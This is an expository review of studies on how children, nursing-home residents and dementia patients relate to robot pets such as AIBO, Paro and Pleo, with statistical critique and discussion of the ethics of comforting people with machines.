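For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues asked 80 children in 2001 and 2002 whether they thought AIBO could be wronged. The children were aged from just under three to just over six. Each spent part of a 45-minute session with an AIBO and part with a plush dog of roughly the same size and colour, and the researchers varied which dog came first. After two or three minutes of free play, they interviewed the child about the dog while the child went on playing with it.

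To keep the sessions short, the researchers asked half of the children about the dogs' bodies and minds ("Can AIBO feel happy?") and the other half about friendship and morality ("Do you think it's OK that I hit AIBO?"). Every child also answered five questions about whether each dog was alive.

The children's answers barely distinguished the two dogs. On average, 66% credited AIBO with mental states and 64% credited the plush dog with them. For social rapport the figures were 76% and 82%, and for moral standing 63% and 67%. Only 25% attributed life to AIBO and 20% to the plush dog. But the video recordings showed large differences in how the children treated them:

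| What children did | Times with AIBO | Times with plush dog |
|---|---|---|
| Showed affection (petting, hugging, kissing) | 294 | 310 |
| Explored or inspected it | 221 | 150 |
| Startled or acted warily | 143 | 1 |
| Tried to get a response from it | 683 | 180 |
| Handled it roughly, hit it or threw it | 39 | 184 |
| Moved it or made sounds for it | 20 | 207 |

All of these differences except the one in affection were statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues argue that the children can't just have been pretending in the same way with both dogs. A child who flinches when AIBO stands up, for instance, seems to believe that it might do something. Their argument is reasonable, but most of the differences arise because AIBO moves on its own. A child has to hop a plush dog towards its toy, whereas AIBO can walk there. Children also learn that they can throw soft toys without breaking them.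 Both objects were dogs, so the study did not test the effect of the animal form.

The children's moral answers were an especially poor guide to how they treated the toys. They granted the plush dog slightly more moral standing than AIBO but mistreated it almost five times as often. A four-year-old asked by an adult whether hitting is OK may well give the answer adults usually want. The children may also have meant that hitting is wrong within the game, and then started a different game.

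Kahn and colleagues also worried about what children would learn from robot pets. They compared caring about AIBO to crying over an old car on its way to the junkyard. They considered such caring derivative, because a person may first have to learn about life and personality from beings that have feelings. They thought children's moral development could suffer if robots replaced those beings. Their study couldn't test this because each child met AIBO only once.

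### Older children with AIBO and a living dog

Melson, Kahn and colleagues, in *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, studied 72 children aged 7 to 15 and compared AIBO with an Australian Shepherd instead of a plush toy. Jarrett (2009), in *What do children make of robot dogs?*, reports that each child played with each dog for 45 minutes. More children attributed physical essences, mental states, sociality and moral standing to the living dog, but over 60% also attributed the last three to AIBO. Older children tended to consider AIBO less real.

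The children's behaviour was mixed too. They were as likely to give commands to AIBO as to the dog, and nearly half of them petted its metallic body gently at least once. But they also prodded AIBO and picked it up like an object. They spent more time touching the living dog and stayed within arm's reach of it for longer. Closeness is one marker of attachment, but 45 minutes is too short to bond with a strange dog. The dog was also warm and furry, which made it nicer to touch than AIBO, and it was much better at following the children around.

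Surprisingly, 76% of the children granted moral standing to AIBO, not far below the 86% who granted it to the living dog. The forum study's figure for AIBO was only 12%. Much of the difference probably arises because the children were asked about AIBO's treatment and had to take a position, whereas the forum members could ignore the subject.

The questions were also flawed, as Kahn and colleagues admitted in 2012. Two of the five were about whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it if the child no longer liked it, and the researchers counted "not OK" as a sign of moral standing. But a child might also object to destroying an expensive computer because it would be wasteful. The 76% therefore probably overstates how many children thought anyone could wrong AIBO, and the 12% probably understates how many owners did.

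Kahn and colleagues designed better questions for their next robot, the humanoid Robovie. They had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with it while a hidden person controlled it. An experimenter then ordered Robovie into a closet, and it objected that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the dark. The researchers asked the children whether putting Robovie in the closet was all right, whether it would be all right in another country where people did such things, and why. They asked the same questions about a person and a broom. Most children believed that Robovie had feelings, could comfort them and could be trusted with secrets. They thought it deserved fair treatment and should not suffer psychological harm, but they accepted that people could buy and sell it.

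Children seem to have reacted more strongly to Robovie than to AIBO, especially in their willingness to trust it with secrets. But Robovie talked and argued on its own behalf, so its human shape may have had little to do with the difference. In their preschool study, Kahn and colleagues had guessed that people would find robot animals more satisfying than humanoids because they would expect less of the animals. The AIBO and Robovie studies can't settle that, since no child met both robots.

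### AIBO and a living dog in nursing homes

Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008), in *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*, tested whether a robot dog could relieve loneliness as well as a real one. According to the review *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness*, 12 residents of long-term care facilities spent time with AIBO, 13 spent time with a living dog and 13 had no visits. All scored at least 30 on a standard loneliness questionnaire and at least 24 on a brief test of mental functioning, a cutoff that excluded people with more serious dementia. The one-to-one visits lasted 30 minutes and took place weekly for eight weeks, according to an Associated Press report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

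Residents visited by AIBO or the dog became significantly less lonely than those who had no visits, and the review reports no significant difference between AIBO and the dog. Both visited groups also reported strong attachment on a modified Lexington scale. General attachment averaged 23.1 for AIBO and 25.5 for the dog, and scores for using the animal as a substitute for people averaged 13.4 and 16.5, but neither difference was statistically significant. The dog scored higher on both measures, and with so few residents, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for it.

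AIBO did score significantly lower on the items about animal rights and welfare (10.3, compared with 12.6 for the dog). Like the forum members, the residents seem to have become attached to the robot but given it less moral consideration. This is better evidence than the forum's 12%, because both groups of residents answered the same questions.

Banks and colleagues found no correlation between how attached residents were and how much their loneliness fell, and concluded that attachment was not what helped. A missing correlation among 25 people is weak evidence for that. If they are right, something else about the visits reduced loneliness. Sara Kiesler, a specialist in human-computer interaction, suggested to the Associated Press that it might have been the person who carried AIBO into the room. Marian Banks delivered both dogs and didn't interact with the residents, but the control group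 had no such visits. A comparison group that received weekly visits with a plush dog would have addressed most of this objection.

In the news report, Banks also said that most of the residents who saw the living dog, a nine-year-old mutt named Sparky, confided in Sparky and told him their life story. Those who saw AIBO took about a week to warm to it, and later petted it and talked to it too. These are the impressions of Banks, who had adopted and trained Sparky, and they don't establish whether residents disclosed less to AIBO.

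Reviewers disagree about how the trial was run. *Trends and Effectiveness* lists it as a randomised trial with 38 participants, and the Associated Press places those 38 in three facilities. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, a review of animals in care homes, lists it as non-randomised, with 42 residents in one home. Another review, *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents*, combined the trial's AIBO result with that of a trial of the robot seal Paro. Each trial had found a significant fall in loneliness, but the combined effect of −0.51 standard deviations was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.24 to 0.22). The best guess is therefore a moderate benefit, but these two trials can't rule out no benefit.

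### Repairs and temple funerals

Sony, under new management, ended the AIBO line in 2006 but continued to provide support and spare parts until 2014. Donath describes how private businesses then took over the repairs. One repairer, former Sony engineer Hiroshi Funabashi, said owners obviously thought of AIBO as a family member and that the word "repair" did not fit. When spare parts became scarce, the only source was other AIBOs that no longer worked. Repairers called these robots "organ donors" and took parts from them only after paying their respects.

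In 2015 the 450-year-old Kofuku-ji temple in Chiba Prefecture held a funeral for 19 AIBOs. They lay on the altar, each tagged with its hometown and its family's name. The head priest said a prayer, which he said would let their souls pass from their bodies. Some people found the funeral touching or silly, and others were offended that robots received rites meant for people, or at least for things that had once been alive.

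The demand for repairs suggests that these owners did not consider their AIBOs replaceable, which is Ainsworth's test of an affectional bond. This evidence is not conclusive, because Sony had stopped selling replacements. A funeral also does not show that the owners thought AIBO had been alive or had moral standing. Donath places the ceremony in the Japanese tradition of kuyō, in which people hold farewell rites to thank useful objects. Seamstresses do this for broken needles, musicians for instrument strings and short-sighted people for their glasses, and presumably very few of them think these objects have rights.

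Donath thinks AIBO differs from a needle in an important way because Sony designed it to seem conscious. People have to use their imagination to see a needle as a being, but AIBO's owners only had to go along with the impression. She assumes that AIBO feels nothing, so she does not conclude that its owners owe it anything. But she worries that people who get used to discarding something that looks up at them and wags its tail may dull their own compassion.

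### The relaunched aibo

Sony brought the robot back in 2018, now with its name in lower case. *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* (Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes the new model, the ERS-1000. It has two cameras, four microphones and touch sensors on its head, back and chin, and it can tell people apart. Its behaviour and personality develop with experience, but owners can reset it. A phone app lets them choose its name, gender and eye colour and feed it virtual food and water, much like a Tamagotchi. The eyes are large and expressive, but the body still has smooth surfaces and visible joints.

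The new aibo can also take pictures and go online. Hobbyists had to add some of these features to the first AIBO themselves. Scientific American's *Teaching Robot Dogs New Tricks* describes a hacker known as AiboPet, whose software let owners share video from their robot's camera and who ended up in a copyright dispute with Sony. Donath calls the original AIBO "innocent" because its designers did not try to extract secrets or sell anything through it. Owners of a connected robot also have to trust the company behind it, and affection for the dog is a poor reason to do so.

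Klumpe and colleagues compared aibo with living dogs in 19 female students at Auburn University in Alabama. Each student spent a month with a Labrador and a month with an aibo, in random order, and met each partner 12 times to pet it, play with it and practise commands. After each month the students filled in a version of the Lexington scale. The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in urine samples the students gave before and after three of the sessions.

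The students reported much stronger attachment to the dogs, by about one standard deviation. The difference was not significant in a statistical model that also included the order of the partners and the students' openness to experience, which the researchers attribute to the small sample. Over the month, the change in oxytocin during a session tended to rise with the dogs and fall with the aibos. But even in the last session the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.064), and that comparison included only about eight students. The hormone results therefore add little to what the students said. In 79% of the 38 questionnaire responses, students said a robot could not be as good a companion as a dog. One student objected that with robots "the human is mainly controlling the robot, which is not genuine".

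The nursing-home trial had found no significant difference in general attachment. The results probably differ partly because every student met both the dog and AIBO, which makes a difference easier to detect and also invites comparison. Nobody in the nursing homes had to rate both. All but one of the students had owned a dog, and they may have judged AIBO by what it lacked. Klumpe and colleagues also chose activities that suit dogs and held the meetings in laboratory stalls, so the students never lived with the robot.

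Klumpe and colleagues think that fur, body heat and simulated breathing could make aibo seem more alive, and that its artificial look may have been a disadvantage. Sony's designers had expected a mechanical look to help the first model. Both views could be right if a mechanical look helps when people compare the robot with other machines but hurts when they compare it with a dog.

For *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026) interviewed five Japanese owners who had lived with an aibo for more than a year. They also looked at the owners' videos and social media posts and visited an aibo café event. The owners saw feelings in how the robot greeted them at the door, approached its favourite people or looked sad after a scolding. They took it as individuality when the robot suddenly wandered off or stopped as if to think, much as Fujita's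 team had intended with the first model. Some owners had several aibos and noticed that the robots imitated one another and had slightly different personalities.

These owners spoke of raising aibo, bought it seasonal clothes and treats, and felt that it needed them. They also found it comforting, and some had named theirs after pets that had died. When an aibo went away for repair, they felt a temporary loss and compared its absence to a stay in hospital. This is at least mild separation distress, even though they knew the robot would come back. It is stronger evidence of attachment than a questionnaire after a month in a laboratory, but it comes from only five people. Miyazawa and Yoshie found them through social media and personal contacts, which favours enthusiasts.

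Aibo brought these owners into contact with other people. They met at cafés and rallies, exchanged business cards with their robots on them, and helped one another online with technical problems. In some households, adult children used aibo's photo-sharing to check on elderly parents. If an owner feels less lonely after a year with aibo, new friends or more contact with family may therefore explain some of the improvement, much as Kiesler suspected that the visitor had helped in the nursing homes.

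## Paro: a robot seal in dementia care tested against a plush toy

Paro is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, with soft fur. Care homes use it mainly with residents who have dementia. Takanori Shibata developed it at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology as a substitute for the animals used in animal-assisted therapy. It needs no feeding and does not set off allergies, so places that cannot allow dogs can use it. The US Food and Drug Administration classes Paro as a medical device.

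Paro is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, about as much as a small newborn baby, according to Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. It cannot crawl, but it moves its neck and flippers, blinks and cries like a real seal pup. *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia* (Liang, Piroth and colleagues, 2017) lists four senses: sight, hearing, balance and touch. Paro's behaviour also depends on internal states and a daily rhythm. It reacts when someone strokes it or talks to it and learns the name its user gives it, and its gestures and cries become more affectionate over time. Its charger looks like a baby's dummy and plugs into its mouth.

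### Why a seal

Shibata had experimented with a robot cat before Paro, and people who knew real cats found fault with it. Hardly anyone has held a baby seal, so few people can tell whether Paro's cries and movements are right. AIBO's designers also wanted to keep expectations low, but they did it by making the dog look like a machine. Shibata could give Paro fur and a lifelike face because few people would compare it unfavorably with a real seal.

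Familiarity also has advantages. Koh, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, interviewed people at an Australian care facility that had bought robotic cats and dogs and a robotic bird. A recreational officer there remembered an earlier robot seal that ended up in a cupboard "because it didn't relate to anybody". The animals that new residents missed were always cats and dogs, and no resident chose the robotic bird.

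One employee's memory is weak evidence, and these residents were not offered a seal. But Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, also report that older people in the United Kingdom seem to prefer robotic cats and dogs to Paro. A robot seal probably disappoints fewer people than a robot cat, and reminds fewer of an animal they loved. But past pets are a poor guide to what someone will like. One of the Australian residents usually preferred dogs but liked the robotic cat better.

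### A trial with a switched-off Paro

The largest trial of Paro is also the one that best separates the robot from the soft toy. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in South-East Queensland, Australia. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that chance assigned whole facilities, rather than individual residents, to one of three conditions:

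- Paro (nine facilities, 138 residents)
- a plush toy (ten facilities, 140 residents)
- usual care (nine facilities, 137 residents)

The plush toy was a Paro with its robotic features disabled. It had the same face and fur as the working robot, which made it an unusually good active control.

Residents in the first two groups had the seal for 15 minutes every Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoon for ten weeks. A research assistant handed it over with a short scripted introduction, left, and came back to collect it. In earlier studies, staff had usually encouraged people to play with Paro, which made it hard to know whether the robot or the staff had helped. On average, residents in the Paro group had about 26 of the 30 possible sessions, and those in the plush toy group had about 24.

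The researchers measured engagement, mood and agitation. They filmed each resident for 30 minutes before the trial began, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and again in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended. In the two seal groups, the film covered the 15 minutes before a session and the 15-minute session itself. Coders recorded how long the resident showed each emotion or behaviour, and the score was the change from the first half of the film to the second. Before the trial and in weeks 10 and 15, care staff also filled in the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, rating how often the resident had shown each of 14 agitated behaviours over the previous two weeks. Totals range from 14 to 70.

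The table gives the differences between groups over the ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals. A difference is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero.

| Outcome | Paro minus plush toy | Paro minus usual care | Plush toy minus usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) | – | – |
| Verbal engagement with the seal | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) | – | – |
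| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) |
| Neutral expression | 0.50 (−1.86 to 2.86) | −3.09 (−5.72 to −0.45) | −3.58 (−5.91 to −1.26) |
| Reduction in agitation, on video | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) |
| Agitation, on the staff questionnaire | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) | −0.90 (−5.92 to 4.11) |

People with dementia looked at Paro clearly more than at the plush toy, by 0.61 standard deviations, and were slightly more verbally engaged with it, by 0.29. The differences between Paro and usual care were small, at 0.20 standard deviations for pleasure and 0.12 for agitation observed on video. Anxiety, sadness and anger did not differ significantly between any of the groups over the ten weeks.

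The trial does not show that Paro pleased people more than the plush toy, because the direct comparison between them was not significant, even though only Paro did significantly better than usual care on pleasure. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from a trivial disadvantage for Paro to an advantage larger than its measured benefit over usual care, so a modest real difference is possible.

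Paro gave more pleasure than the toy at first. In week 1 its lead was 5.51 points (2.95 to 8.06), or 0.59 standard deviations. By week 5 the lead had shrunk to 1.62 and was no longer significant, partly because residents had begun to enjoy the toy more. They looked at Paro much more than at the toy throughout, by 13.8 points in week 1 and 12.3 in week 10. So the movement still held their attention after most of the extra pleasure had gone. By week 15 the researchers detected no lasting benefit from either seal.

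### Why the two measures of agitation disagreed

The video coders saw less agitation with Paro than under usual care, while the staff questionnaire showed no significant difference. The simplest explanation is that the two measures covered different periods. The coders compared the minutes with Paro to the minutes just before. The questionnaire covered two weeks, or 336 hours, of which a resident spent an hour and a half with the seal, so Paro could calm someone in every session and still make almost no difference to the two-week total.

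The questionnaire data were also poor. Many care staff left the form incomplete or blank, especially in week 10, and the paper gives change scores for only 209 of the 415 residents. Moyle and colleagues filled gaps with each resident's last recorded score, which tends to hide change. They also suggest that Paro may not relieve agitation that comes from an unmet need. A resident who paces because she is in pain or needs the toilet will probably keep pacing after being given Paro.

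The video coding could also be biased, because coders could see whether a resident was holding a seal. Moyle and colleagues assigned each coder to only one group, so that nobody compared the groups directly, and the coders agreed closely with one another. This reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. Residents in the other groups also had a visitor who brought them something halfway through filming, while those in usual care did not, so some of the calming effect may come from the visit.

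### What the plush toy changes

On video, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents given neither Paro nor the plush toy. Residents who held the toy, which had no working sensors or software, differed little from the Paro group on either outcome. Holding a soft, heavy animal may therefore account for most of the benefit. Without the toy group, the results would have looked moderately encouraging for the robot, and a reader could easily have credited its sensors and software.

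The remaining outcome is engagement, on which a moving object should most easily do better, as AIBO did with preschoolers. Engagement still has some value in a care home, where Moyle and colleagues found that residents mostly sat, lay down, slept or walked aimlessly when nothing was going on. But Paro costs about £5,000, and they conclude that a home with limited resources may use a soft toy animal effectively instead.

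Both objects were seals, so, as with AIBO and the plush dog, the comparison does not test the animal form.

### Movement, sleep and pain

Residents in the same trial also wore armbands that recorded their movement, so these measurements did not depend on observers who could see the seal. *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* (2018) reports that after ten weeks the Paro group's daytime step count had fallen more than that of the usual-care group (p = 0.023). The Paro group's night-time steps (p = 0.028) and daytime physical activity (p = 0.026) had also fallen more than those of the plush-toy group. Sleep did not improve.

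This is the trial's best evidence that Paro has an effect beyond engagement that the toy does not. Fewer steps could mean less restless wandering or less exercise for frail people, and the armband cannot distinguish the two. The researchers also made many comparisons, and several p-values were only just below 0.05. Some differences persisted in week 15, when nobody had held the seal for five weeks, and it would be odd for afternoon sessions with Paro to reduce night-time walking that long afterwards.

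Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, combined the armband data with those from another trial and found no significant effect on steps, though people given robots spent about half an hour less lying down during the day. The review *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment* includes four Paro trials, and Paro significantly improved sleep at night in only one of them.

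The other armband trial was a pilot that gave people more time with Paro. Pu, Moyle and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Using PARO for People Living With Dementia*, studied 43 people in three facilities who had both dementia and chronic pain. One group spent 30 minutes alone with Paro five days a week for six weeks, and the other had usual care. Researchers observing signs of pain scored the Paro group 0.514 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.254 to 0.774). The Paro group also took 1.175 fewer as-needed medicines (0.145 to 2.205).

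Staff ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression did not differ significantly. As in the Queensland trial, researchers watching the sessions saw more benefit from Paro than staff judging the resident's life as a whole. The fall in medication is more interesting because it could spare people side effects. But staff decide when to give these medicines, and they knew who had Paro. The trial also did not compare Paro with a plush toy, so the seal's sensors may again have made no difference.

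*Effect of a Group-Based Personal Assistive RObot (PARO) Robot Intervention* (2024) describes a randomised trial of group Paro sessions for older adults with mild dementia. Its outcomes were cognition, the autonomic nervous system and mental well-being, none of which measures attachment. People with mild dementia would be good candidates for a study of attachment, because they can answer questions about a robot much more reliably than most of the Queensland residents could.

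Inoue and colleagues tested whether more frequent sessions with Paro work better. They randomised six Japanese group homes to one-hour sessions either once or three times a week for a month, with one robot on the table for every four or five residents. Among 85 people, the burden caregivers reported fell by 3.29 points more in the three-session group (0.32 to 6.26). The difference in symptom severity was not significant (1.98 points, −0.15 to 4.10).

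No group went without Paro, the once-a-week group started with clearly worse symptoms, and the caregivers knew how often each group had the robot. The researchers also excluded anyone who disliked Paro. Shibata co-wrote the paper, so an independent repeat would be especially useful.

### Cheaper cats and dogs

The robotic cats and dogs in recent studies are mostly Joy for All pets, which meow, purr or bark and respond to touch and movement. Koh and colleagues put the price of these pets at A$250–300, compared with about A$8,000 for Paro. Few homes have reason to buy Paro if the cheaper pets work as well.

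Bradwell and colleagues ran a trial in eight care homes in Cornwall, England. Four homes received a robot cat and a robot dog in January 2020 and used them as they liked, while the other four had to wait. After four months, scores for neuropsychiatric symptoms such as anxiety, apathy and delusions had fallen by 9.58 points in the homes with the pets and risen by 2.76 in the others, on a scale from 0 to 120. Staff also found residents' symptoms less disruptive. The two groups did not differ significantly in agitation alone, challenging behaviour or communication.

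This effect is much larger than any in the Queensland trial, but the study design was weaker. In the homes with pets, the staff who scored the symptoms knew about the pets and presumably hoped they would help. The comparison group got no plush toy. Covid-19 broke out during the trial, and 15 of the 41 participants in homes with pets died before the follow-up, compared with 5 of the 42 in the other homes. That left 63 people in the analysis. The two groups fared so differently during the first lockdown that their results may have differed for many reasons other than the robot cats.

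The Cornish homes used their pets far more than the Queensland protocol allowed. In the staff's diaries, an average interaction lasted 3.9 hours, and some residents kept a pet all day and all night. Staff also said that interest did not wear off. Perhaps people need to live with a robot for it to do much good, in which case 15-minute sessions were a poor test of Paro. A trial that gave some homes ordinary stuffed cats for the same four months could test this.

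### The pooled results

The newest meta-analysis, by Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, covers 34 randomised trials of robots with 2,476 patients, from children with autism to people with dementia. For agitation, they combined four trials, all with Paro, and found an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations (interval −0.07 to 0.71), which was not significant. Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly (0.44, interval 0.03 to 0.84). Leaving out almost any one of the six trials behind that result made it non-significant, and the largest effect among the six came from the robot cats and dogs in Cornwall. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

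A year earlier, Fan and colleagues had concluded that robots reduce agitation in dementia by 0.36 standard deviations (0.17 to 0.56). Kim and Jeon's estimate is nearly the same size but less certain, partly because the reviews included different trials and partly because Kim and Jeon used a method that produces wider intervals when there are few trials. With four trials, the wider interval is safer to rely on. A small average benefit is still more likely than none, but most of these comparisons were with usual care, so they cannot show that the benefit depends on using a robot.

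Fan and colleagues also compared animal robots with humanoid ones and report that appearance made no difference. Depression, for example, improved by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations with animal robots and worsened by 0.07 with humanoid ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). With so few trials, this means only that they did not detect a difference, and the estimates are consistent with a real advantage for animals. The animal and humanoid robots also differed in many ways besides shape.

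*Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* summarises a Spanish trial that compared Paro with a humanoid robot, Nao. In one phase, the trial assigned nursing-home residents to Paro, Nao or usual care. In another, it assigned residents to Paro, a living dog or usual care. It measured apathy, cognition, neuropsychiatric symptoms and quality of life, but not attachment, so it could not show whether residents became more attached to Paro than to Nao.

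### Signs of attachment

Hardly any of the outcomes in these trials measure attachment. Pleasure and agitation are moods and behaviours, and a person can enjoy time with an object she wouldn't miss. Looking at Paro and talking to it show interest, which a bond probably requires, but people can be interested in an object without being attached to it. The AIBO trial in nursing homes did use a pet-attachment questionnaire. Such a questionnaire would have been difficult to use in Queensland, where residents averaged about 7 out of 30 on a test of mental functioning.

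The better evidence is how people behaved when the robot was present and when it was taken away. In the Queensland videos, anger rose with Paro compared with usual care in weeks 1 and 5. Moyle and colleagues reviewed the recordings and found that a few residents accounted for the increase. Some were angry because the session had interrupted them or because other residents kept handling the seal, and some because the research assistant took Paro away. Anger at Paro's removal looks like separation distress, though anyone may resent losing something enjoyable after 15 minutes.

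Liang and colleagues gave Paro to 15 people with dementia to use at home for six weeks, as well as in sessions at a day centre. In the sessions, they smiled more and talked more to staff than a comparison group did, but their dementia symptoms did not improve. One woman was often anxious in the mornings, but her carer found that with Paro she could be left alone without becoming distressed. Paro's role here is close to that of a safe haven in Ainsworth's sense, or of a child's blanket in Winnicott's. Another carer said that Paro gave her relative "something to look after, cuddle and love", which reverses the roles by making the seal the one in need of care.

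Staff in Cornwall also reported that residents cuddled the cats and dogs when anxious, but fed them and fussed over them too. They mentioned love, a sense of ownership, and jealousy when residents had to share. At the facility Koh and colleagues studied, one resident's daughter said her mother had never thought of the place as home "till the dog came along", and she was ready to protest if anyone took it away. A resident said of his robot, "it almost feels a part of me."

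These accounts are more convincing evidence of attachment than any mood score in the trials, but they come from a few people, often staff who liked the pets. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a review, also mentions strong bonds in some people with dementia. It found only one study that measured loneliness with a scale, and the participants did not have dementia. A fairly simple test would be to leave a working Paro with some residents and a switched-off one with others for several weeks, and record which group more often turns to the seal when upset and asks for it when it is gone.

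There is even less evidence on whether residents confide in Paro. In an earlier New Zealand trial listed in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did the home's dog, but talking to a seal doesn't necessarily mean confiding in it. The remarks Liang and colleagues quote are compliments, such as that Paro had "pretty eyelashes" or was a "good boy".

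### Does the comfort depend on a false belief?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow criticized robot pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), when AIBO was the best-known example. He argued that people gain much from owning one only if they delude themselves that it loves or needs them. He thinks people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, so designers who encourage the delusion act wrongly, even if it makes the owner happier.

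*In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), by Robert and Linda Sparrow, applies this argument to the care of old people. The Sparrows hold that most people want others to actually care about them, not just seem to. If so, a resident who feels loved by a machine is worse off than she believes, much like someone whose friends secretly despise her.

One reply is that many users know the robot is a machine. Two people in Liang and colleagues' trial dismissed Paro as "just a toy" and said they would rather have real animals. But this reply applies least to the people Paro is meant for. Staff in Cornwall repeatedly mentioned residents who thought the robot pets were real. Residents who interacted with the pets had much more severe dementia, scoring an average of 33 out of 54, compared with 15 for those who did not.

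The plush toy result also casts doubt on the Sparrows' premise that residents feel better because they think the seal is responding to them. If that were so, a switched-off seal should have comforted them much less, but it did about as well on mood. Holding something soft may be soothing whatever one believes about it, and some carers in Liang and colleagues' trial said this about Paro's fur. The result isn't decisive, because a person with severe dementia may think a plush seal is alive too, and Moyle and colleagues did not measure what residents believed. A direct test would compare how much Paro comforts residents who take it for an animal and residents who don't.

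Defenders of Paro also say that pretence is not deceit. A child who feeds a doll hasn't been tricked, and neither has an adult who cries at a film. In the Japanese trial, staff announced "PARO is here" and invited residents to play with it, and in neither case did they say it was alive. But pretending requires being able to stop, and some residents cannot, so what matters morally is how their carers act. Handing a resident the seal without comment seems innocent. Telling her that it missed her all weekend is a lie, however kind, and so is saying yes if she asks whether it is alive.

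The last reply is that comfort matters, because a frightened woman's fear is real and the alternative to the robot may be a sedative. One officer interviewed by Koh and colleagues complained that coworkers sometimes medicated agitated residents who would have been fine with a robotic cat. Sparrow himself calls the duty to perceive the world accurately a weak one, and it is hard to see how it could apply to someone who can no longer keep track of what is real.

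This seems right, but it supports less than Paro's defenders might want. The measured comfort is small, and a plush toy provides much of it while seeming less alive. False beliefs can also cause distress. Five of the 18 robotic pets used in Cornwall broke, and a resident who believes her cat is alive may think it has died when it stops working. The deception objection is strong against carers who tell residents that a robot loves them, but fairly weak against offering the robot to someone who plainly enjoys it.

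### Robots and human care

The Sparrows also feared that robots would reduce old people's human contact. They thought even a cleaning robot could do harm if a chat with the cleaner was one of the few conversations in a resident's day. This objection is separate from the one about deception, because it applies only if a home cuts staff, whether or not residents know Paro is a machine.

There is pressure to substitute robots for people in care. Inoue and colleagues note that Japan's government promotes care robots partly because it expects a shortage of workers, and they designed their sessions to need as little staff time as possible. Moyle and colleagues say that Paro should not replace staff time and suggest using it when staff are busy with someone else. Kim and Jeon recommend robots only as an addition to human care, with someone there to support their use.

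At the facility Koh and colleagues studied, the robot pets also gave staff a reason to enter withdrawn residents' rooms and start a conversation. The daughter whose mother had taken to the dog said it "lets her off the hook" when she visited, because she felt less pressure to support her mother. Feeling less pressure could make relatives visit more often, but it could also make visits easier to skip.

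Bradwell and colleagues describe a hospital trial in which 80 older patients had a robotic cat or dog for their whole stay and another 80 had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. Those with the robotic pet were less lonely, had less delirium and fell less often. Because the pet stayed with the patient while the student left after 15 minutes, the trial does not show that a robot is better company than a person, or justify cancelling the visits. A third group that got both would have made the trial more useful.

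## Pleo: boredom at home and distress at its mistreatment

Pleo is a robot baby dinosaur that the American company Ugobe began selling in 2007. It is roughly the size of a small dog and has rubbery skin, unlike Paro, which has fur. It purrs and babbles when someone pets it, and it hangs its head and tail when nobody has paid it attention for a while. Like AIBO, it matures over time, but more slowly if its owner neglects it.

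In studies of Pleo, families who had one at home often lost interest in it. But people who watched a video of someone hurting one were upset, even if they had never seen a Pleo before.

### Six families with a Pleo

Ylva Fernaeus and colleagues (2010), in *How Do You Play with a Robotic Toy Animal?*, placed a Pleo in each of six family homes for two to ten months. The families had been keen to borrow one. They petted it, tickled it and made it their own, but later described an experience that fell well short of their hopes. In time they played with it only briefly before putting it away with the other toys, or ignored it unless friends were visiting.

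The families expected a toy but kept comparing Pleo with a living pet. They complained that it did not walk about, fetch things or respond to sounds as a dog would, and its subtler reactions did not make up for this. They compared it with a dog even though no one has seen a live baby dinosaur, which should have protected Pleo from comparison even better than being a seal protects Paro. Making a robot an unfamiliar animal may keep people from finding fault with its cry or gait, but they still expect it to behave like a pet. Paro probably avoids this problem because people hold it in their laps and so don't expect it to move around or fetch.

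Pleo was also inconvenient to use. One owner reports on the personal website Wayne's This and That that the battery took three hours to charge and gave an hour or less of play. The columnist behind Game Developer's *My Week with Pleo* found the robot hard to ignore when it drooped as if lonely, but still thought it best to switch it off. Owners did not have to look after a Pleo while its battery was flat, as Donath's argument about off switches would suggest.

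Six families are too few to show how often people lose interest, and some owners did bond with their Pleos. Mattias Jacobsson (2009) studied blogs by Pleo owners and found that they enjoyed dressing their robots up with accessories. When a robot had to be replaced, some owners wanted to keep the one they had, which suggests an affectional bond. But owners who blog about their Pleos are likely to be fonder of them than most owners are.

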